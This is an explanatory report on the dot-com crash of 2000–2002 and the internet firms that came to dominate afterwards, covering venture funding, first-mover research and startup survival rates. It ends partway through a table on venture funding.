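# Technology stock crashes and the firms that dominate afterwards: the dot-com bust and AI investment

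## The internet boom and crash of 1995–2002

The dot-com bust was a collapse in the share prices of internet, telecommunications and computing companies that began in March 2000 and ended in October 2002. Investors had bid those shares up for about five years as use of the World Wide Web spread from universities to homes and businesses. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the companies listed on the American exchange that most technology firms chose, lost more than three quarters of its value and took fifteen years to regain it. Hundreds of young companies closed, but internet use kept growing, and a few internet companies, some founded before the crash and some after, later became some of the most valuable in the world. Commentators on the investment boom in artificial intelligence now often cite the bust, usually as a warning but sometimes to reassure.

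A company's *market value* is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. An *initial public offering* (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. *Venture capital* (VC) is money that specialised funds invest in young private companies in exchange for shares. A *crash* is a fall of 40% or more in a sector's share prices within about two years, though some studies use a different threshold. A *bubble* is a rise in asset prices beyond what later earnings justify. Price data are enough to identify a crash, but identifying a bubble also requires a judgment about what the shares were worth.

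### From Netscape to the peak

On 9 August 1995 Netscape Communications, whose Navigator browser had opened the Web to people without technical training, sold shares to the public at $28. They traded at $75 within hours and closed the day at $58.25. *A Short Note on the Size of the Dot-Com Bubble* (DeLong and Magin, 2006) disputes the view, common among journalists, that the bubble began that day. Someone who bought the whole Nasdaq index that day and held it until November 2005 earned 9.3% a year after inflation. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US central bank, asked in a speech how anyone could recognise "irrational exuberance" in asset prices. Someone who bought the index then and held it until the same date still earned 8.1% a year. The earliest buyers to lose money over the period were those who bought in November 1998. The result depends on the end date chosen,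 but it suggests that the index was wildly overpriced only in the last year and a half of the boom.

The Nasdaq composite accelerated in the same way. It first closed above 1,000 in July 1995, a few weeks before Netscape's listing, and took three years to double. According to Fox Business' *Milestones for the Nasdaq composite*, it first closed above 3,000 on 3 November 1999 and above 5,000 on 9 March 2000, so the rise from 3,000 to 5,000 took four months. Goldman Sachs puts the index's gain for 1999 at 86%.

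Internet shares in the narrow sense rose much faster than that. Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania*, followed some 400 companies that the bank Morgan Stanley classed as internet businesses, and found returns of over 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000. By then these companies accounted for a fifth of the trading in US public companies but only 6% of their market value, so the dot-coms proper were a small part of what was about to fall.

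Some prices in those last weeks are hard to justify on any theory. In March 2000 the network equipment company 3Com sold a small part of Palm, its handheld organiser subsidiary, to the public. It promised to give its own shareholders the rest later that year, at 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81. Each $82 share of 3Com therefore carried a claim on about $143 worth of Palm, which makes sense only if the rest of 3Com had a negative value. DeLong and Magin note that the anomaly lasted more than two months.

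### The fall

The Nasdaq closed at its peak of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. Five weeks later it was down 34% (Koerting 2022, *Dot-coms*). It ended the year at 2,470.52, according to figures carried by Mondo Visione, which was 51% below the peak and already a crash by the definition above. It fell for another twenty-one months, to its lowest close of 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002, the same level as in August 1996 (Pastor and Veronesi 2004, *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*). Between the Nasdaq's peak and that low, the broader S&P 500 index fell 44% and the Dow Jones average of thirty large companies fell only 27% (AP 2013).

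Explanations differ on why prices began to fall in March 2000. An account that TED published lists five interest rate rises by the central bank in 1999 and early 2000, analysts' advice to hold fewer internet shares, and above all the weakness of the companies that had listed late in 1999. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, emphasise the Christmas season of 1999. Online sales doubled or trebled, but early in the new year it became clear that few of the sellers were making a profit, and they could no longer blame start-up problems. Ofek and Richardson focus on the expiry of "lock-ups", in which founders, employees and early backers promise not to sell their shares for some months after an IPO. An unusually large number of lock-ups expired during 2000, and internet shares fell by as much as 33% against the market in the six months after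 their lock-ups ended.

These explanations can all be true, and the last two fit together well, since insiders would have known the Christmas results best. Interest rates seem the weakest explanation for the whole decline, because the index kept falling even when the central bank later cut rates far and fast.

Index figures in accounts of the crash often differ by a few points because some are closing values, the last of the day, and others are intraday values, the highest or lowest the index reached during trading.

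| Nasdaq Composite | Closing values | Intraday values |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 5,048.62 (10 March 2000) | 5,132.52 (10 March 2000) |
| Trough | 1,114.11 (9 October 2002) | 1,108.49 (10 October 2002) |
| Fall | 77.9% | 78.4% |
| Peak regained | 23 April 2015 | 18 June 2015 |

Even careful sources mix intraday and closing values when they report the Nasdaq's fall. Reuters' *Nasdaq surpasses Internet-bubble peak to set new record* (2015) gives closing values for the peak and the bottom, but its figure for the fall, 78.4%, is the intraday one. Goldfarb and colleagues compare the intraday peak with a closing value from September 2002, two weeks before the bottom.

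The dollar loss is less certain than the percentage loss, partly because estimates cover different companies and periods. Nasdaq companies were worth $3.6 trillion at the end of 2000, after a 31% fall that year, so they had been worth about $5.2 trillion at the end of 1999. If their value moved with the index, they were worth roughly $6.5 trillion at the peak. *2000 NASDAQ Decline Led to $3 Trillion Loss in Market Value* (2002), a press release from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, covers only the months to January 2001. Goldfarb and colleagues give $4.4 trillion for the decline to September 2002, and the Computer History Museum's *The Dot Com Boom…and Bust* gives $5 trillion for technology companies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Point by falling point, stock losses sap economy's spunk* gives $5.5 trillion, but for all US stock markets up to June 2002. For Nasdaq alone, a loss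 of $4 trillion to $5 trillion looks about right.

The Nasdaq index closed above its old peak on 23 April 2015, at 5,056.06. Fortune (2015) notes that this comparison ignores fifteen years of inflation. It also ignores changes in the index's membership. By 2015 Apple and Google had replaced Microsoft at the top, and Facebook was in fourth place. In March 2000 Google had not yet sold shares to the public, and Facebook did not exist. Reuters reports that on the day of the new record the technology companies in the S&P 500 were, as a group, still 21% below their level of March 2000. Companies that had not been part of the crash therefore contributed a good deal to the Nasdaq's recovery, which makes it a poor guide to how shares bought in 2000 performed.

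### How the money went round

A startup without profits depends on investors' money, and in the 1990s the returns from earlier startups helped fund new ones. Pension funds, university endowments and other institutions committed capital to a venture fund as "limited partners", who supply the money but do not pick the investments. The fund's managers bought shares in startups. After a few years, or much sooner at the height of the boom, a startup held its IPO and the public bought shares. Once the lock-up ended, the venture fund could sell its shares and return the proceeds to the limited partners. With cash in hand and encouraged by the high returns, they then committed money to the next fund.

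Economists call this recycling, and Goldfarb and colleagues describe how rising share prices increase the amount of money recycled. If public investors will pay more for internet companies, private ones become more expensive too. To buy the same fraction of each startup as before, a venture capital firm must then invest more in each one, so it must raise a larger fund.

The last investors in the chain were the IPO buyers, an unusual number of whom were private individuals. Ofek and Richardson found that in March 2000 institutions held 25.9% of the typical internet company, compared with 40.2% of the typical non-internet company. They also found that the largest pension funds kept a smaller share of their money in internet stocks than the market as a whole did, although pension money had helped to create the dot-coms.

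The cycle of venture funding stops when the IPO market closes. Goldfarb and colleagues count 44 internet IPOs in the third quarter of 1999 and none in the last quarter of 2000, and new commitments to internet venture funds shrank to almost nothing in the following year. When a fund cannot sell its shares, its limited partners get no money back to reinvest, and the fund tends to put its remaining cash into companies it already owns. Founders with new ideas in 2001 suffered most, even though their businesses had nothing to do with the failures.

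Investors withdrew their money from internet companies instead of moving it from bad ones to better ones. Goldfarb and colleagues offer a model that explains why. Venture managers take a share of the profits but bear none of the losses, so they take more risk than their investors would like. If investors cannot see what kind of project the managers are backing, a run of failures makes them withdraw entirely, even when the managers have already learned from those failures. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that limited partners are sophisticated and can probably see more than the model assumes. The argument fits ordinary IPO buyers better, and their departure was enough to stop the circle.

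### Retailers, networks and equipment

The most famous casualties sold goods on the Web or ran "portals", sites such as Yahoo where people began their browsing. Ofek and Richardson's index of internet companies rose more than elevenfold in two years and had lost all of that gain by the end of 2000, which implies a fall of over 90% in ten months. The index also includes other internet businesses, so it is only a rough measure of this group. Koerting reports that more than two hundred internet companies folded in 2000.

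Pets.com, which sold pet food and supplies, shows how such a company used up its cash. Like many of its peers, it followed a strategy called Get Big Fast, which meant spending heavily to win market share before rivals did and postponing profit. The theory was that the first large seller in each market would keep its customers and become almost impossible to displace. From February to September 1999, Pets.com took in about $619,000 in sales and spent $11.8 million on advertising. It sold its goods for roughly a third of what it had paid for them, so every new customer added to its losses. Its chief executive, Julie Wainwright, predicted "a make-it-or-break-it Christmas" for the whole trade. Retailers preparing for Christmas 1999 believed they needed two or three times their existing server capacity, more customer service staff, and a great deal of advertising.

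Pets.com held its IPO in February 2000, a month before the market peaked, and raised about $82 million. Because it lost money on each bag of dog food it sold, the proceeds lasted only a few months. The company then needed new investors, and by the autumn there were none. It announced in November 2000 that it was closing.

The companies that built telecommunications networks were far larger than the dot-coms. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces their boom, which began in 1997, to new technology and regulation that made forecasts of demand highly uncertain and, as it turned out, highly inaccurate. These companies failed differently from Pets.com because they had borrowed money instead of spending their shareholders'. Noam (2006) puts the industry's accumulated debt worldwide at over $1 trillion and the fall in its share values at $4 trillion, and reports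 that capital investment dropped by half. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, but the cables they had laid remained in the ground.

The equipment maker Cisco sold the routers that direct internet traffic to both dot-coms and network builders, so it lost orders from both groups in the crash. Its business was profitable and it survived, but its shares fell 86% according to Encyclopedia.pub; other accounts differ by several percentage points. The shares took more than 25 years to pass their dot-com record, according to a 2025 Bloomberg headline listed beside Koerting's article. For a decade or more, an investor who bought Cisco at the peak did little better than one who bought a company that failed, even though Cisco kept selling routers and the internet kept growing.

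Economists still disagree about whether this was a bubble. DeLong and Magin are certain that it was, at least by 1999. They cite the Palm episode and the lack of any news big enough to explain either the final doubling of the index or its collapse. Pastor and Veronesi answer "not necessarily", because when nobody knows how fast a company will grow, a small chance that it becomes the next Microsoft can justify a very high price, even if the price later collapses.

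The internet's later success does not settle that argument, since a technology can succeed while most of the people who bought its early shares lose their money. A harder question is how the crash affected the companies that came to dominate. It may have helped them by clearing away rivals and leaving behind cheap network capacity and many programmers looking for work. It may have delayed them by cutting off the money that young firms depended on. It may also have made little difference, if the internet would have produced a few giants that decade anyway.

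## When the dominant internet firms were founded, funded and listed

Many of today's largest internet companies were founded before the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000 and went public afterwards. Whether the winners came after the crash, as is commonly thought, therefore depends on whether one counts from a company's founding or its IPO.

### Twelve dominant firms

From here on, a *dominant firm* is one of the twelve most valuable companies that set out to serve the general public through a website or an app. This definition excludes private companies, makers of chips and devices, and firms that sell software mainly to businesses. The values come from Stock Analysis' *Biggest Companies by Market Cap*, which ranks companies whose shares trade in the United States. The ranking is undated, but its revenue figures place it in about May 2026. Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, trades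 in Hong Kong but is too large to leave out, so its value, for 31 March, comes from PwC's *Global Top 100 companies* (2026).

| Company | Founded | Last funding before the peak | First listed | Value ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 1998 | $25m from two venture firms, June 1999 | August 2004 | 4,880 |
| Amazon | 1994 | €690m convertible bond, February 2000 | May 1997 | 2,910 |
| Meta (Facebook) | 2004 | – | May 2012 | 1,570 |
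| Tencent | 1998 | $2.2m, around early 2000 | June 2004 | 556 |
| Netflix | 1997 | $30m, July 1999 | May 2002 | 369 |
| Alibaba | 1999 | $20m, January 2000 | September 2014 | 333 |
| Uber | 2009 | – | May 2019 | 152 |
| PDD (Pinduoduo and Temu) | 2015 | – | July 2018 | 142 |
| Booking (formerly Priceline) | 1997 | Public share sales, 1999 | March 1999 | 120 |
| Spotify | 2006 | – | April 2018 | 89 |
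| MercadoLibre | 1999 | $7.6m, November 1999 | August 2007 | 79 |
| Airbnb | 2008 | – | December 2020 | 79 |

Only two of the twelve, Amazon and Booking, listed before the March 2000 peak. Five were founded before it but listed afterwards: Alphabet, Tencent, Netflix, Alibaba and MercadoLibre. The other five were founded after the peak. The second group accounts for 55% of the twelve firms' total value of $11.3 trillion, Amazon and Booking for 27%, and the five youngest firms for 18%.

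The claim about winners is therefore right about when the firms listed but mostly wrong about when they were founded. Ten of the twelve went public after the peak, but seven, with 82% of the value, were already in business by then. An investor in 2000 who considered only listed companies would have missed most of the future dominant firms.

These counts depend somewhat on the rule for choosing companies. Salesforce, which sells business software over the Web, was founded in 1999 and listed in 2004. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, was founded in 2006, and ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, in 2012. The next two companies in the ranking that fit the rule are Carvana, an online car dealer founded in 2012, and NetEase, a Chinese games company founded in 1997 and listed in June 2000. If all five were added, nine of the seventeen companies would have been founded before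 the peak, but still only two would have listed before it. The companies' values are much less stable than the dates. PwC put Alphabet at $3,475 billion on 31 March, so the company gained about 40% within weeks.

The funding dates are closer together than the founding dates. Four of the five companies that straddle the peak raised money in the nine months or so before it, and Tencent did so at about the peak. Netflix raised another $50 million in April 2000 and MercadoLibre about $46 million in May, in deals that investors had probably begun to discuss before prices fell. If the founders had started a year later, they would have been looking for money when new commitments to internet venture funds had almost stopped. None of the twelve companies began in the nearly four years between the peak and Facebook's launch in February 2004. That gap fits poorly with the popular claim that great firms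 are founded in recessions, though Airbnb and Uber date from the recession of 2008–09, and twelve companies are too few to settle the question.

Pets.com and hundreds of other companies also raised money in the same months, late in the boom, and failed. A list of successful companies leaves out these failures, so it isn't evidence that raising money then made the successful ones succeed.

### What became of the leaders of 2000

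Any table of today's giants is prone to *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. The remedy is to start with the companies that looked dominant in early 2000 and follow them forwards. The twelve below were among the most valuable internet companies on American exchanges, each worth more than about $20 billion at its high in the winter and spring of 1999–2000. A few sellers of business software, such as Commerce One and BroadVision, reached similar values and also did badly, so adding them would not make the overall record look better.

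| Company | Business in 2000 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| AOL | Internet access and portal | Merged with Time Warner in 2001, separated in 2009; Verizon bought it for $4.4bn in 2015 |
| Yahoo | Portal | Refused about $45bn from Microsoft in 2008; sold its main business to Verizon for $4.5bn in 2017 |
| Amazon | Retail | Independent, worth $2,910bn |
| eBay | Auctions | Independent, worth $50bn |
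| CMGI | Holdings in internet startups | Lost over 99% of its share value; became a logistics company |
| Internet Capital Group | Holdings in business-to-business startups | Lost over 99% of its share value; wound up from 2018 |
| Exodus | Data centres | Bankrupt in 2001 |
| Akamai | Faster delivery of Web pages | Lost over 99% of its share value; recovered and independent |
| Inktomi | Search technology | Yahoo bought it for $235m in 2003 |
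| InfoSpace | Content for websites and phones | Left the internet business and changed its name |
| Ariba | Purchasing software | SAP bought it for $4.3bn in 2012 |
| VeriSign | Security and Web addresses | Independent; runs the .com registry |

Amazon is the only one of the twelve leaders of 2000 that is also among the twelve of 2026. Three others are still independent. Bankruptcy was rare even in this group. More often, a firm was sold years later for a small fraction of its old price.

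An investor who put equal sums into all twelve companies at their highs would have earned a return not far from the market's, provided that they did not sell Amazon after it had fallen by 94%. The other eleven did very badly as a group. Amazon's highest close of the boom was $106.69, in December 1999, which is $5.33 after adjustment for a later share split. At the $270 that Stock Analysis gives for 2026, each dollar invested at that close had become about $51, which alone would have made the whole basket worth 4.2 times its cost. The S&P 500 index rose from 1,527 in March 2000 to the more than 7,100 that PwC reports for late April 2026, or 4.6 times its earlier level before dividends.

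It was also hard to pick the survivor after much of the crash had happened. George Day, a marketing professor at the Wharton business school, had predicted the shakeout in November 1999. When it came, he told Knowledge at Wharton which companies he expected to win. He named Yahoo and eBay among the young internet firms, for their new business models and their record of adapting, and favoured Schwab, REI, Lands' End and Staples among established companies. He thought Priceline was "a shadow of its former self" and advised it to drop telephone calls, cars and mortgages and keep to its niche in airline tickets. He advised people who were thinking of founding a dot-com not to do it.

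Day's reasoning and some of his advice were good, but Priceline, renamed Booking, is now worth more than twice as much as eBay. Much of its rise came from Booking.com, a Dutch hotel site that it bought in 2005 for about $130 million. Nobody could have predicted this from Priceline's accounts in 2001. A few years after the crash, it was still unclear which internet firms would dominate. In his IT World Canada column *Revenge of the dot-coms*, David Moschella was right that internet companies were beating older rivals, but he named Google and Yahoo together as the leaders of online advertising and counted the file-sharing service Kazaa among the successes.

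### Amazon: a bond sold in time

Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, and its IPO in May 1997 raised only $54 million. The company later borrowed much more by selling *convertible bonds*, which pay interest but also let the holder exchange them for shares at a price fixed in advance. When investors expect a share to keep rising, they value that option highly and accept less interest. Amazon sold $1.25 billion of these bonds in early 1999 and another €690 million (then about $680 million) to European investors in February 2000, about a month before the Nasdaq's peak.

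Amazon needed the money from its February 2000 bond. It lost $1.4 billion that year, partly through write-downs of its stakes in other dot-coms, and by the middle of 2001 its cash and securities had shrunk to about $600 million, less than the bond had raised. Without the bond, Amazon would have had to cut its spending earlier and much harder, or find a rescuer when few investors wanted to back an online shop. It might still have survived, since AOL was willing to invest $100 million in July 2001. But of all the dominant firms, Amazon benefited most clearly from the boom, and it sold the bond only weeks before the crash began.

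Amazon's shareholders waited far longer than its creditors. The shares fell to about $6 in the autumn of 2001 and did not pass their old high until October 2009. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, notes that Amazon's first profitable full year was 2003, and that after 2005 its total losses since its founding still exceeded its total profits by $2 billion.

Boom money cannot be the whole explanation, because Webvan, an online grocer, also had plenty of it. In the first half of 1999, Webvan took in $395,000 and lost $35.1 million. It nevertheless signed a $1 billion contract for 26 highly automated warehouses, each able to replace about 18 supermarkets. It built three, which ran at 30% to 40% of capacity, and filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Amazon also built warehouses ahead of demand, but by 2000 it had $2.8 billion in sales.

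Saylor Academy's *Barriers to Entry, Technology, and Timing* offers another explanation, that today's internet giants were mostly the first to move with a profitable model and that established rivals were slow to respond. Barnes & Noble, the largest American bookshop chain, took seventeen months to respond to Amazon. The point about slow rivals is plausible, but the one about a profitable model is harder to accept for Amazon, which took nine years to report an annual profit.

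Amazon's gains from the crash are less clear. Some of its competitors failed, including the toy seller eToys, which had listed in 1999 and went bankrupt in 2001, but its strongest competitors were chains of physical shops, and they survived. The crash also forced Amazon to economise, which may have helped it. In January 2001 it dismissed about 1,300 people, and it had recently begun to let other merchants sell on its site so that it could earn fees without buying inventory. It is impossible to know whether Bezos would have done these things anyway. Amazon's cloud computing business, which accounts for much of the company's present value, started in 2006 and owes little to the boom or the bust.

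### Google: a late arrival in a crowded market

Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed PageRank, a method of ordering search results, as graduate students at Stanford. It ranks a page by how many other pages link to it and gives more weight to links from important pages. Public research funding supported the work, so the central idea did not come from the boom or the crash. Page and Brin founded Google in September 1998, after Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote them a cheque for $100,000.

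The venture firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each invested $12.5 million in Google in June 1999, when search already looked like a settled business. AltaVista, Excite, Lycos, Infoseek and Inktomi already competed in search, and Macmillan's *Examples of Network Goods Facing Virtuous and Vicious Cycles* lists AltaVista as the leader from 1997 to 2000. Google's 1999 revenue was about $220,000. The boom probably helped Google raise the money, since an investor in a cautious market might well have turned down a sixth or seventh search engine with no plan for making money.

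Google then spent slowly. It lost under $15 million in 2000 and made a small profit in 2001, a terrible year for online advertising. Most of its revenue came from short text advertisements beside the search results. It later adopted a system in which advertisers bid for search terms and pay only when someone clicks. Another startup of the boom, GoTo.com (later renamed Overture), had introduced that system in 1998. When Google went public in August 2004, at $85 a share and a value of $23 billion, it had no pressing need for the money. Within months, Sequoia's $12.5 million investment, made nine months before the peak, was worth about $4 billion, more than 300 times the original amount.

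The crash hurt Google's competitors. CMGI, which owned most of AltaVista, planned to list it in the spring of 2000 but had to give up. Overture bought what was left of AltaVista in 2003 for $140 million. Excite's parent company went bankrupt in 2001. The crash also let Google hire good engineers whom other companies had laid off. But Yahoo chose Google to supply its search results in June 2000, when most of these rivals still had money. That suggests Google was already winning because its results were better, and that the crash sped up its rise.

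*Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) offers some support for this from a very different market, prescription drugs. It found that late entrants with an innovative product grew faster than the pioneer, won more repeat purchases and slowed the pioneer's growth. Late entrants without one did worse than the pioneer on most measures. Doctors choosing drugs are not much like people choosing search engines, but switching to a better search engine is, if anything, easier.

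### Facebook: after the crash, with some of the boom's money

Mark Zuckerberg, who was fifteen when the Nasdaq peaked, launched Facebook at Harvard in February 2004. Facebook is the only company in the table above that was founded after the crash and is worth more than $1 trillion.

Even so, Facebook's first outside money is linked to the boom. Peter Thiel invested $500,000 in the summer of 2004. He had co-founded PayPal, a payments company that raised $100 million within weeks of the market's peak and would probably have failed without that money. eBay, one of the leaders of 2000, bought PayPal for $1.5 billion in 2002, and much of Thiel's wealth came from his share of that deal. The connection is real, but I would not give it much weight, because a fast-growing website can usually raise half a million dollars, and Facebook's next backer, the venture firm Accel, invested $12.7 million less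 than a year later.

The crash's effect on Facebook is less clear. It removed one early competitor, SixDegrees, which had opened in 1997 and closed around the end of 2000, but Facebook's main rivals, Friendster and Myspace, appeared later. Macmillan lists Friendster as the leading social network from 2002 to 2004, Myspace from 2005 to 2008 and Facebook from 2009. Facebook overtook both in a market that barely existed when share prices collapsed. It benefited from cheap computing and the spread of fast home connections, but so did Friendster and Myspace.

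### Does the first entrant win?

Get Big Fast rested on the belief that the first company to enter a market keeps it. This belief was respectable in the 1990s and was supported by a good deal of data, most of it from PIMS, a large database of self-reported business data. In PIMS, pioneers had an average market share of about 29%, and 70% of market leaders were pioneers.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that those figures rested on two errors. The database included only businesses that still existed, so failed pioneers could not lower the average. Successful companies also tended to remember themselves as pioneers. In PIMS, 52% of businesses described themselves that way, sometimes several in the same market. In a later book, excerpted in MarketingProfs, they call these errors survival bias and self-report bias.

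Their remedy was to read hundreds of articles and books written at the time, covering 50 product categories from chewing gum to video recorders, and look for the first company to sell each product. The date of a source matters because views of a market change. For example, a financial magazine in the 1960s called Howard Johnson's the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains", a description that a modern reader would guess referred to McDonald's.

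In 36 of the categories, they could identify the pioneer and follow it to the present. They compared each pioneer with the *early leader*, the company with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market around 1990 | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis also measured how much of the old result came from survivorship bias. The pioneers' average market share rose from 10% to 19% when they left out those that had failed, so including the failures explained roughly half of the gap between their figure and the usual 30%.

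The comparison with early leaders is not entirely fair, because an early leader has by definition already succeeded and should therefore do better than a pioneer, which is known only to have come first. But the comparison does show that the company that takes over a market is usually not the one that opened it.

Other critics dispute how the study defines a market. It counts 3M, whose Thermofax copier went on sale in 1950, as the pioneer of copying machines, and Xerox as a latecomer of 1959. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying, which they consider the relevant market. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that if critics can narrow the market until the winner comes first in it, no evidence could ever count against the advantage of pioneers. Both sides have a point. Google was the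 first search engine to rank pages by PageRank, so a narrow enough definition would make it a pioneer, but few people in 1999 would have called that a separate market.

Later results are mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. Lieberman and Montgomery found good evidence that pioneers gain market share, weaker evidence on profit and contradictory evidence on survival. Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage*, found that pioneers earned higher profits for about 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that, because their costs were higher. Min's dissertation, *Order of market entry and survival risk*, may explain some of the disagreement over survival. It found that pioneers survived more often than the companies that followed them among industrial products that improved on something familiar, but not among really new products. Selling over the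 Web in 1996 was closer to a really new product, though an online pet food shop was arguably an improvement on something familiar.

Lieberman's 2007 paper on the dot-coms found that being first brought little advantage unless certain other conditions held, according to Julius Baer's *First movers*. One is a *network effect*, which makes a service more valuable to each user as others join. eBay had one, since buyers attract sellers and sellers attract buyers. As strategy+business points out, a shop that sells new goods from its own stock does not have one, and many of the companies that spent most to be first were shops of that kind. Lieberman never turned the paper into a finished study. He told UCLA Anderson Review, for *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, that he kept running into the problems he had criticized in other people's work, such as deciding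 whether a company that enters two days after another also counts as first.

Lieberman cites Amazon as a first mover that succeeded, but says in the same interview with Julius Baer that other booksellers were online before it. One of them, Book Stacks Unlimited, began taking orders by computer in 1992, three years before Amazon opened. Google arrived about five years after the first Web search engines, and Facebook seven years after SixDegrees. These delays are close to the five years that Golder and Tellis found for early leaders in postwar markets. Amazon and Google both started before the crash.

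## How many dot-com firms survived, and why too few may have entered

Amazon, Google and the fallen leaders of 2000 were exceptional companies, so their histories reveal little about how ordinary internet startups fared. On the best available evidence, about half of those startups failed. Three business professors, writing in strategy+business, reported that people they asked informally usually guessed around 90%.

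That evidence comes from Goldfarb and colleagues, who drew the unexpected conclusion that the boom may have produced too few internet companies. They set out the details in an April 2006 working paper and published the final version in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2007. The 2007 abstract repeats the four main findings: belief in Get Big Fast was widespread; investment rose and fell most sharply in internet and information technology companies; dot-coms survived at least as often as firms in other young industries; and their survival did not depend on private funding.

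### The Business Plan Archive sample

To measure survival without survivorship bias, researchers need a list of startups compiled before anyone knew which would survive. Kirsch had been collecting dot-com companies' papers since 2002 in the Business Plan Archive, which the Library of Congress supports, according to Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Research Sheds New Light on Dot-com Bust* (2006). One batch came from a venture capital fund in the north-eastern United States that opened in 1999, managed $75 million and had ties to a leading internet portal. The fund had kept the requests for money it received, including those it rejected.

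Goldfarb and colleagues started with 1,142 of these requests, of which 1,003 came from businesses that depended on the internet for revenue. From those 1,003 they removed 205 that had never started trading and ten with incomplete records, which left 788 firms. A firm counted as an entrant only if it had built a website and had something for sale. Counting the 205 as failures would lower the survival rate from 48% to 38%. But studies of other industries also leave out firms that never got past a plan, so the 788 firms are the right sample for comparison with those studies.

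The researchers counted a firm as surviving if it, or a company that had bought it, still offered the service described in its business plan in 2004. They checked this using the Internet Archive, which has stored dated copies of websites since 1996. If a site was still online but had not been updated for years, they counted the firm as closed from the date of the last change. They also counted as closed another 63 firms that had blocked the archive from showing their pages, and assigned each a closing year at random. Both decisions probably make the survival rate look slightly lower than it was.

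By this test, 376 of the 788 firms, or 48%, were alive at the end of 2004. (The paper's breakdown by funding implies 367, but the difference is too small to matter.) Because the firms had started in different years, this is not quite a five-year survival rate, though the university's press release and many later accounts call it one. Adjusted for age, the estimated five-year survival rate is 53%. Firms that opened in 2000 did worst. By the end of 2004, 65% had closed, compared with 50% of those that opened in 1999 and 35% of those that opened in 1996 or earlier.

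The sample overstates how well the oldest firms survived. A company that opened in 1996 and closed in 1998 could not have written to a fund that opened in 1999, so the sample includes only early firms that lasted until then. This probably explains why just three firms in the sample closed during 1999. Goldfarb and colleagues attribute the jump in closures in 2000 to investors' renewed interest in profit. They may well be right, but some of the jump must come from how the sample was selected.

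One fund's applicants may also not resemble dot-coms in general. About a tenth of them later raised venture capital elsewhere, and the researchers compared these with other venture-backed technology companies. They found few differences in the number of funding rounds or the total raised, and some signs that the sample included weaker firms than usual. No such check is possible for the other nine tenths. Haigh and Kirsch (2007), in *Industry Emergence*, include a summary that applies the 48% to an estimated 50,000 internet ventures started between 1994 and 2001. This goes well beyond the evidence, because founders who never looked for venture money could not be in the sample.

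Press reports have made the opposite mistake. VentureBeat's *only half of bubble era companies out of business* describes the sample as dot-coms that received venture capital in 1999. The firms had sought venture capital, but only 14% had received it from any venture firm by 2004.

The magazine strategy+business reports that 55% of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for trade between businesses were still active two years after September 2002. The survival rate was therefore near one half in two samples assembled in different ways, and no comparable evidence supports the popular claim of a 90% failure rate.

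### Cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin

The dot-coms' 48% survival rate was lower than that of new American manufacturers, about two thirds of which last five years. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that the proper comparison is with other industries when they were new, and they use earlier research on four of them. Several of these went through a shakeout, a sharp fall in the number of firms in a young industry.

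| Industry | Share of firms leaving each year |
|---|---|
| Cars | 15% in 1900–09; 21% in the shakeout of 1910–11; 18% over 1910–19 |
| Tyres | 10% in 1905–20; 30% in the shakeout of 1921; 19% in 1922–31 |
| Televisions | 15% in 1950–52 |
| Penicillin | 5.6% in 1943–54; 6.1% in 1955–78 |
| Dot-coms in the sample | 14% on average in 2000–04, from 6% in 2000 to 19% in 2004 |

Dot-coms closed at about the same rate as early carmakers. Penicillin makers lasted much longer, and so did tyre makers before their shakeout. Goldfarb and colleagues think their estimate of the dot-com exit rate is too high, because they had no data on firms that entered after the sample ended. Leaving out new entrants raises the measured exit rate because it shrinks the total number of firms. In the television data, it at least doubles the measured rate after the shakeout.

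Other differences make the dot-coms look better. One of the studies of carmakers counted only firms that had exhibited a car at a motor show, which is harder than putting up a website. A website is also cheap to run, so a founder with another job could keep a tiny internet business going for years, while a tyre factory without customers has to close.

The survival rate depends more on how takeovers are counted. Studies of factories usually count a takeover as an exit, but here the 57 firms that found a buyer count as survivors. Without them, the survival rate falls to 40%. The researchers tried to identify which of these firms had sold out of desperation, but gave up because every announcement presented the sale as good news.

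Among better-funded companies, takeovers were far more common. Wang's *Technological Innovation and Market Turbulence* (2006) cites counts by Webmergers, a firm that tracked dot-com deals. Webmergers estimated that 7,000 to 10,000 dot-coms had raised outside money. Between spring 2000 and spring 2003, at least 3,892 were sold and 962 closed or went bankrupt. Somewhere between a tenth and two thirds of the funded dot-coms therefore disappeared in those three years, depending on whether sales are counted as disappearances.

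### Did venture money help?

In the sample, startups that venture capitalists funded lasted only slightly longer than those they rejected, even though venture capitalists are supposed to pick the better startups and then improve them with advice and supervision.

| Private funding received | Firms | Survived to the end of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 478 | 47% |
| Up to $1.1m | 110 | 41% |
| $1.2m–$9.2m | 121 | 43% |
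| $9.4m–$25m | 39 | 49% |
| More than $25m | 40 | 67% |

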